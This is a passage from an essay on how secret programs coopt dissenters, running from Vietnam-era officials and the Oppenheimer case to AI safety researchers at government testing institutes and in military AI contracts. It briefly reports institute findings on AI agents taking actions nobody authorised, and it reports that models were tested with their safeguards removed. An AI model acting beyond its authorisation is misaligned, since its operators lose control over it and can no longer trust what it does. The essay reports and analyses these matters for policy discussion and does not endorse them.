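Other officials, like many of the advisers Primack and von Hippel described, kept quiet to save their influence for a later issue. They called this influence their effectiveness, a mixture of training, style and connections. Thomson saw even rich and famous men keep quiet, though their place in history was secure. Officials also stayed because they hoped to prevent a few bad things. Thomson thought resigning was especially hard for American officials because, unlike British ministers, they had no seat in parliament to go back to. AI researchers can leave more easily, as long as private labs and universities will still hire them.

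The doubters were also useful because they could talk sympathetically to the war's critics. A colleague of Thomson's who had dealt with Indochina since 1954 spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations, much of it answering letters and meeting delegations. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. Meanwhile, the policymakers, most of whom had no doubts, continued their work.

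The director of an AGI program could easily invite a safety researcher to argue against each training run, then start the run on schedule anyway. The researcher could also easily end up spending most of the week assuring Congress and former colleagues that the program took safety seriously.

Thomson was writing from memory about people he knew, after a policy he opposed had gone badly. He accepted that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Not every defeated dissenter has been coopted, since leaders may listen properly and still disagree. Ball's case looks more like cooptation because he was heard and overruled again and again.

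### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

Thomson's colleagues ignored people they knew well. Daniel Ellsberg thought secrecy also stopped officials from learning from anyone outside. In late 1968, while working at RAND, he gave Henry Kissinger, Nixon's incoming national security adviser, a warning he wished he had received years earlier. TaoSecurity's *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets* (2015) reproduces the passage from his memoir in which he told Kissinger to expect perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances higher than top secret.

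Ellsberg said that Kissinger would first feel exhilarated, then foolish for having written about these subjects for years without knowing what insiders knew. Within a few weeks he would be used to the new information and think everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to notice how limited and misleading the information could be.

Daniel Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger that access to secret information could make him "incapable of learning from most people in the world" (*Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge*, Mother Jones, 2010). Whenever an expert without clearances gave advice, Kissinger would have to wonder whether they would say the same if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg says this exercise is so exhausting that people give it up and stop listening. He adds that an official who has to lie about what he knows begins to think only about what he wants the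 other person to believe.

Ellsberg said he had seen this in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. But he is the main witness to the conversation, and he published his account of it more than thirty years later. The Nation's review of the memoir, *Who Will Tell the People?*, questions how well he understood his relations with other people. His account remains plausible because it assumes only that officials have many secrets and little time, not that they have bad motives.

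Insiders are sometimes right to discount advice from people who lack the facts. An outsider might recommend a safeguard that has already failed in the program. But an outsider's argument that a certain test cannot detect deception may be sound regardless of the program's results. A cleared researcher who dismisses it should be able to tell at least a cleared colleague which secret fact refutes which step.

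### How weapons scientists became comfortable

In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied how people became nuclear weapons scientists at the Livermore laboratory. He had been a peace activist and, according to MIT News, had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. His views began to soften when he debated a Livermore scientist at a high school and found that the man believed passionately that his work was important and honourable. Three years later, in 1987, Gusterson moved to Livermore.

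He spent two and a half years there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). He had no clearance, so he could not watch the secret work. He got to know scientists in the town and interviewed them about their lives. He also studied the protesters.

New staff needed a Q clearance, which gives access to nuclear weapons secrets. Yee (1998), reviewing Gusterson's book, notes that Gusterson treated getting one as a rite of passage. Investigators looked into a newcomer's private life, and those who passed could enter areas and join conversations closed to everyone else. They then had to keep much of their working life from their families and could discuss it only with colleagues.

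Gusterson also found that the scientists learned to control their feelings about weapons, partly through dark humour. He argued that nuclear tests helped too, because a successful test reassured the people who had worked on it that they could control the bomb, which made it easier to believe that deterrence was also under control. Many scientists were deeply convinced that their work was moral. Some were Christians, and Yee reports that local churches took a very different position on the laboratory from their national organisations.

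Other accounts suggest that staff thought less about the ethics of their work. Donald King, an administrator, left a weapons laboratory to join the antinuclear movement. In his view, which the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces, most employees had needed a well-paid job and never thought much about whether the work was moral. Debra Rosenthal, who wrote about Los Alamos and Sandia, said that scientists there never talked about the ethics of what they did. These accounts may be compatible with the earlier ones, because someone can settle a moral question when they take a job and then see no reason to raise it again, especially if everyone around them has settled it the same way.

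#### What the fieldwork can support

Gusterson could watch daily life and ask people how they had changed, but he could not measure how much the laboratory had changed them. To do that, he would have needed to question the same people before they joined and some years later, and compare them with similar scientists who went elsewhere. People already comfortable with weapons were more likely to apply. Those who became uncomfortable could leave, so a study of current staff would tend to miss them.

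He also found a number of liberals at Livermore who had opposed the Vietnam War and disliked the policies of Reagan and Bush. Working on weapons had not made them agree with the government about everything, but it had most likely made designing nuclear weapons seem normal to them. A safety researcher in an AGI program might likewise keep their politics and their worries about AI, but get used to training dangerous systems.

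Gusterson came to like and respect people whose work had frightened him, without taking a job or being told any secrets. Outside critics who often meet a program's staff could change in the same way, which may make them fairer judges.

### The case against Oppenheimer

By 1953 Robert Oppenheimer had left the committee that advised against the hydrogen bomb, but he was still a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to keep secrets from Oppenheimer. In December Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, told him that his clearance was suspended and that he could resign or ask for a hearing.

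Oppenheimer chose a hearing, which began on 12 April 1954 before a three-member board and lasted almost four weeks. Most of the charges concerned his friendships with Communists before and during the war, and the false story he had told security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The charges also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. The FBI was listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing on what it heard.

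Edward Teller testified that he did not think Oppenheimer disloyal but would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands. Vannevar Bush objected that the board seemed to be trying a man for his opinions. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, partly because he had not supported the program enthusiastically enough after Truman approved it.

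On 29 June the commission agreed by four votes to one. It based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations and denied that it was punishing him for his views on the bomb. His false story in 1943 was a real offence, and a security officer could reasonably worry about it, but officials had known about it for years and had kept trusting him. Strauss hardly needed a hearing just to keep secrets from Oppenheimer, because the commission could have let Oppenheimer's consulting contract expire the next day.

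#### What it did to other advisers

The Oppenheimer hearing did not drive scientists out of government. Isidor Rabi, who had called the hydrogen bomb evil and defended Oppenheimer at the hearing, was chairing the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee and stayed on. Hans Bethe, another defender, continued to advise on weapons and later worked for the test ban. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, but the laboratory continued to design bombs.

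Advisers had all seen that an official could reopen an old, half-forgotten lapse after a dispute over policy. Some probably became more careful, but nobody can know how much advice they withheld. The case also damaged trust among physicists, many of whom shunned Teller for years.

After Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Francis Bator, a Harvard professor who had worked in Johnson's White House, wrote to Kissinger. He asked the government not to respond by limiting the clearances of "the right set of outsiders", in which he included himself, according to Davis's memorandum *Francis Bator Writes on Security Clearances* (1971). Kissinger replied that all the security procedures were under review. If advisers can lose their access because of one person's leak, they have a reason to avoid troublemakers and police each other.

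Public critics faced punishment too. In 1952 the State Department refused Linus Pauling a passport, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had helped with his petition against nuclear tests. He refused to give them. But Pauling could still speak and publish, and he had no clearance to lose.

#### The decision in 2022

In August 2022 leaders of the American Physical Society wrote to Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, about the handling of Oppenheimer's case. In December she vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to deny him a security clearance, because the commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. *Oppenheimer: Vacated but not Vindicated* (Wellerstein, 2022) describes earlier campaigns that had failed. Its subtitle is accurate, since Granholm did not reconsider whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance.

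In Vermont Business Magazine's *Leahy on DOE's decision to vacate flawed 1954 decision*, Senator Patrick Leahy presents Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm's order in the Oppenheimer case as a reassurance to government scientists, famous or not. It offers them little reassurance, because it came 68 years after the original decision and 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, and it left the *Egan* rule on clearances unchanged.

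### Insiders who kept their views and outsiders who may not

Inside access does not always change what people believe. George Ball argued against escalation in Vietnam until he left the government. At Sandia, Bob Peurifoy warned about old nuclear weapons for more than fifteen years. Matthew Meselson advised the government on biological weapons for six years without coming to support them. Joseph Rotblat still believed in his original reason for joining Los Alamos when he left. These people are famous partly because they held out, so we can't infer from their cases how common that was.

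But an institution can coopt dissenters without changing their beliefs. Ball kept his opinion, and his colleagues used it to feel better about their own. Meselson and Peurifoy had more effect, perhaps because neither relied solely on his superiors' goodwill. Meselson had his professorship and outside allies, and Peurifoy had a veto over new weapons.

Outsiders also depend on people they may not want to offend. A few donors, above all Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), have paid for much of the AI safety research outside companies, and a researcher might hesitate to publish an argument that a main donor's strategy was harmful. Groups that test companies' models depend on those companies for access. A public critic who lives on subscriptions or donations may lose supporters by admitting that the program has fixed something. Nobody seems to have studied these groups as closely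 as Gusterson studied Livermore, so it is unclear whether the pressure on them is weaker or just less familiar.

Outsiders have an advantage because they can usually look for another donor or audience, and others can read and criticise what they publish. A cleared adviser may become too comfortable with the institution in meetings that no critic will hear about.

### Departures from AI companies

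Many safety researchers have left AI companies since 2024, especially OpenAI. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, told *Fortune* that the company's staff working on long-term AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought the decline was "people sort of individually giving up".

Resigning in protest is easy to confuse with resigning out of discouragement. Protesters leave to change the company, so they say what is wrong and what they want. Discouraged people leave because they no longer expect to achieve much there. Their resignations may be just as strong a sign that something is wrong, but they put less pressure on the company.

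Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 was partly a protest. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Less than two weeks later he joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure was closer to pure protest. He refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares.

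Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, partly because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and said lack of support was not the reason. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the document was harmless and linked his dismissal to a warning he had given the board about security. OpenAI disputed the connection.

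These statements are imperfect evidence of motive. People who leave may want to work with former colleagues again or may own shares in the company, and those who leave quietly go unnoticed. Staff also change jobs often across the industry, so a departure alone is weak evidence about safety.

The clearest result was that OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement agreements. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let staff raise concerns with regulators and the public. Some signed anonymously because they still worked at OpenAI. The letter was more useful than separate departure statements because it brought together former employees who could speak freely and current employees who still knew what was happening.

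There is little sign that the departures changed which models OpenAI trained. They may have made the remaining staff easier to ignore, as Hirschman's railway example would suggest, although Anthropic gained some of the people who left. Researchers who left a single state program would have no such competitor to join at home.

### How a researcher could tell

Someone who joins an AGI program may change their mind without having been coopted, for example because they discover that a danger is smaller than it looked from outside. They should then be able to name the evidence, in a classified note if necessary, and explain why it would have persuaded them before they joined. If they can say only that the people are thoughtful and the problem is more complicated than outsiders realise, their view may have changed only because they got used to working there.

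Each sign below can also have an innocent explanation, so each comes with a way to check. A researcher could go through them every few months.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders welcome the researcher's objections but always go ahead | The objections were weak | List the last five, and note whether anyone changed a plan, added a test or gave a reasoned answer |
| The researcher mostly reassures outsiders | They explain things well | Compare the hours spent on this in a month with the hours spent with people who make decisions |
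| They keep saving their influence for a bigger issue | The current issue is minor | Write down which issue they are waiting for, and a date by which they will object anyway |
| They dismiss critics who lack a clearance | A secret fact really does refute the critics | Identify that fact and the step of the argument it defeats |
| They have softened one of their conditions for leaving | The original wording was poor | Ask whether they would have accepted the new wording before they joined |
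| They could not afford to resign | They have ordinary bills | Work out how many months they could live without the salary, and ask another employer about a job |

An outside critic could make a similar check by looking for the last time they publicly gave the program credit or disagreed with the people who pay them.

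## What AI researchers have been able to do inside and alongside governments

Nobody has yet worked in a known government AGI program. But some AI researchers test models for public agencies, and others work for companies whose models run on classified military networks. Officials decide much of what both groups can see and say, as they would in such a program.

### The UK and US testing institutes

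Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute and belongs to the science ministry. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, when the Trump administration turned its focus from safety to innovation. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

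Both institutes employ people AI companies would want to hire. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, heads AI safety at the US center. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, describes the US center's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, but reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff.

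Transformer puts UK funding at almost six times the American level, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. Congress gives the US center $10 million a year, and Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, so both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Companies agree to tests, including before release | Companies agree to tests, including before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
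| Publication | Publishes findings, some of which also appear in companies' own safety documents | Stopped publishing assessments in June 2026 on White House orders |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Links to security agencies | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre | Can test in classified settings with staff from other agencies |

Pay affects whom the US center can recruit. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that people able to test advanced models could easily earn more at private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted them to come for limited "tours of duty". A researcher unsure about government work could try it that way, provided the secrecy rules stopped applying when they left.

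CAISI has better access to models than most outside researchers. It announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who had found a way around its refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, but the number of tests done there does not seem to be public.

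#### What the UK institute has published

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. Transformer points out that neither lists any from the US center. The US center may have found some and reported them secretly, so the difference is better evidence of what each government body can make public than of which has better testers.

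The UK institute also published reports in 2026 on AI agents that took actions nobody had authorised. Such reports embarrass the developer, and they resemble the warnings a safety researcher in an AGI program would most want to give. The institute published them even though it depends on companies for access and so had a reason to stay quiet. Companies have kept working with it, and Microsoft announced a new testing agreement in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

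State employees can criticise powerful AI companies in public, at least in Britain. But the companies are mostly American, and British ministers lose little when an American model looks unsafe. The institute's staff have not had to report publicly that their own government's system disobeyed its operators. Ministers would find that report much harder to tolerate, especially if they had told Parliament that the system was under control. Outsiders also cannot tell what the institute has chosen to leave out.

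#### Why the US center stopped publishing

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give the US center new models to test before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had instructed the center to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times).

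In June, after Trump had signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Testing continued internally.

The officials had some reason for caution, because Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks and a detailed public report on such a model might help attackers. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the government to give security more weight when evaluating models. But that risk would justify cutting dangerous details from the reports, not stopping the reports altogether, as the officials did. Some of their colleagues thought Cairncross was trying to take over work that the center was already doing.

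The halt was supposed to last only while agencies carried out the order, but the center was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials there could change or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money. If both happen, a researcher on the staff might have more influence over officials and less over anyone else.

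Outsiders also know little about the testing scheme that grew out of the order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing hacking abilities in early August. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that, at about the same time, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and members of Congress attacked its approach as "ad-hoc".

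The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. Without them, outside experts cannot check whether the tests miss something important.

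#### Who has led the US center

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. In April 2026 the job went to Collin Burns, a safety researcher who had worked at Anthropic, but he held it for only four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising where he had worked. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

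Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. He was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight reignites*. Officials gave no public reason, although one said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting director, and there was still no permanent director in November.

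Fall's departure may have been routine, but Burns's was not. Many of the people best qualified to test advanced models have worked at one of a few companies, any of which could come into conflict with the White House. A researcher could accept a government post on excellent terms and lose it within a week because of a former employer's politics.

#### Who blocked Mythos and Fable

The government's testers have no power to stop a model, but the government did stop two in June 2026. The Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models were unavailable for nearly three weeks, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions and said the company had dealt with the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

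The US center seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between people with influence over Trump, in which the tests mattered little. Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access. Fall held technical meetings with the company and officials while others argued over what to do.

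A safety researcher might have welcomed the order to cut off access but could not have counted on it, and the same few officials could lift it just as quickly. Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much AI safety research. Still, the account is consistent with the center's absence from Gold Eagle, a White House program launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities.

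Members of Congress from both parties want to make the center permanent. A bill that a House committee passed unanimously would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. The bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the center, but companies would still not have to follow its advice.

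### Anthropic's two limits

The US military was using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026, the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

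Officials argued that the military must be free to make any lawful use of technology it has acquired, and that a vendor should not decide how it conducts operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and because a commander needs to know that a system will not refuse a lawful task halfway through an operation.

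Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because the government can lawfully buy scattered records about people and use AI to combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If he was right about the law, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would still have allowed the surveillance he feared.

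Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later, on 27 February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company.

#### Two courts, two answers

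Anthropic filed one lawsuit in California and another in Washington, D.C. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude." The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to its models after delivering them. Lin found that Anthropic had no such access and noted that officials were still discussing work with the company on Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.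 She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

Anthropic then lost in Washington, in a case that concerned a different legal rule. On 25 September an appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, and the majority found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design it to refuse work the military considered necessary and permitted.

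The federal court's majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but the supply chain risk label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The two courts disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic may be unable to alter a model it has already delivered but still able to train the next one to refuse more. The appeals judges also said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions in the California case. Their decision left the Pentagon free to keep removing Claude and to forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including further review.

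Katsas's reasoning should worry safety researchers more than the fate of one contract. Safety researchers routinely train models to refuse certain requests, and the court let the Pentagon treat a company's ability to do this as a security risk. Staff in an AGI program could avoid this problem by getting officials to approve each restriction, but they would then have to give up any restriction aimed at the officials themselves.

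#### What the refusal changed

Anthropic could keep its conditions only because it was willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon did not accept them, and by May it had agreements with other companies for classified work. Anthropic's refusal to drop its conditions therefore led the Pentagon to change suppliers, but only gradually, while Trump's June memorandum made the government's policy on vendors' limits firmer.

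The dispute also made military uses of AI a matter of public debate, and OpenAI added tighter wording on surveillance to its own contract three days after the government blacklisted Anthropic. Officials' continuing interest in Mythos suggests that a supplier that is hard to replace keeps some bargaining power even after a refusal.

An individual researcher would have less protection than Anthropic had. The company could argue its case in the press and then sue over the punishment. An employee with a security clearance who objected to a secret use of AI could not describe it publicly, and courts rarely question a decision to revoke a clearance.

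### OpenAI's cleared researchers

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, and described the terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted the military to have good AI and hoped to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs. It asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and said Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

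OpenAI ruled out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. One safeguard was that cleared OpenAI engineers would help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

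#### What the published terms allow

The researchers appear in OpenAI's own summary of the agreement but not in the contract language it quoted. OpenAI said they would help improve the systems over time, but not how many there would be, which uses they would see, or whether anyone had to wait for their approval. None of the published terms lets them halt a use of the model, take a complaint outside the company, or tell the public that they objected. "In the loop" could mean that they review every new use or that they get a monthly summary.

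OpenAI itself kept more definite powers. It runs the models from its own cloud service and has full discretion over its safety software, including classifiers (programs that detect and can block forbidden requests). It also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. A cleared researcher who found a forbidden use would therefore need to persuade OpenAI's managers to act. Those managers would risk losing a large customer, and they would know from what happened to Anthropic how the government might respond.

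The contract's limits depend heavily on existing law. It allows the model to be used for all lawful purposes. One clause forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

OpenAI answered that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The quoted language supports this most clearly for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, while its general references to law and policy are undated.

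The company also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, and that this agreement covers only the cloud. That limit rules out a drone that carries the model on board and has lost its radio link. It may not rule out a cloud model that picks targets and sends them to a connected weapon, so the safety software and the people watching it would still matter.

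The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. This directly addressed one of Amodei's objections, although the word "intentional" makes it debatable whether the ban covers data on Americans that the military collects while watching someone else. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

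#### What an outsider can check

| Promise | Who could act if someone broke it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers in the loop | OpenAI | That OpenAI made the promise |
| Safety software under OpenAI's control | OpenAI | How its public models behave, which may differ from the classified versions |
| No intentional surveillance of Americans | OpenAI, by ending the contract; Congress, if it found out | The published wording |
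| Models run only in the cloud | OpenAI | Almost nothing without a leak or an investigation |

By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public account of what the cleared researchers had seen, opposed or changed. That would be expected whether they were doing their jobs well or nobody was consulting them. Without revealing any operation, OpenAI could publish facts such as how many researchers held clearances and how often they had asked for a change and got it.

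Trump's June memorandum requires suppliers to get approval for material changes to systems the military depends on, which makes the position harder to judge. OpenAI had said three months earlier that it kept full discretion over its safety software, including the right to update classifiers. If the memorandum applies to those updates, officials might be able to refuse one that a safety researcher had requested.

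A researcher considering such a post should ask to read the contract and to have their powers written into it. At a minimum, the contract should give them the right to see records of how the military uses the model, and should name an executive who must answer their objections within a fixed time. Even with these rights, OpenAI and the Pentagon would still make the final decision.

### Protests by AI company staff

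Some employees with no official part in the military agreements opposed them. In late February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to support Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI's stated limits covered the same subjects, but its contract accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March over the agreement. She objected that the company had announced it before settling the safeguards, and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation had deserved more thought. Her complaint was mainly about how the company had made the decision, and she could explain it publicly because the agreement had been announced. OpenAI had strengthened the wording on surveillance five days before she resigned,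 and her departure led to no known change in the contract.

Two days after Kalinowski resigned, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They signed as individuals and argued that, with no law governing these uses of AI, the limits developers set are an important protection. They also argued that punishing a company for setting them would discourage experts from speaking about the risks.

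Lin's later rulings matched what the signers wanted, but Anthropic had made the main free-speech argument itself, so it is hard to tell how much the brief mattered. The brief did show the court that some researchers at Anthropic's competitors thought the company's limits were reasonable. The signers also kept their jobs, at least at first, which few people with a security clearance could expect after a public dispute with the Pentagon.

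In April about 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified AI work. They thought that was the only way to be sure Google's models would not do serious harm, because staff might never learn how the military was using the models on a classified network. Google went ahead with a classified agreement within days.

Google employees had been more successful in 2018, when thousands protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, but other companies, including Palantir, continued the work. By April 2026 several of Google's competitors had shown they would accept classified work, so the Pentagon could probably have replaced Google just as easily.
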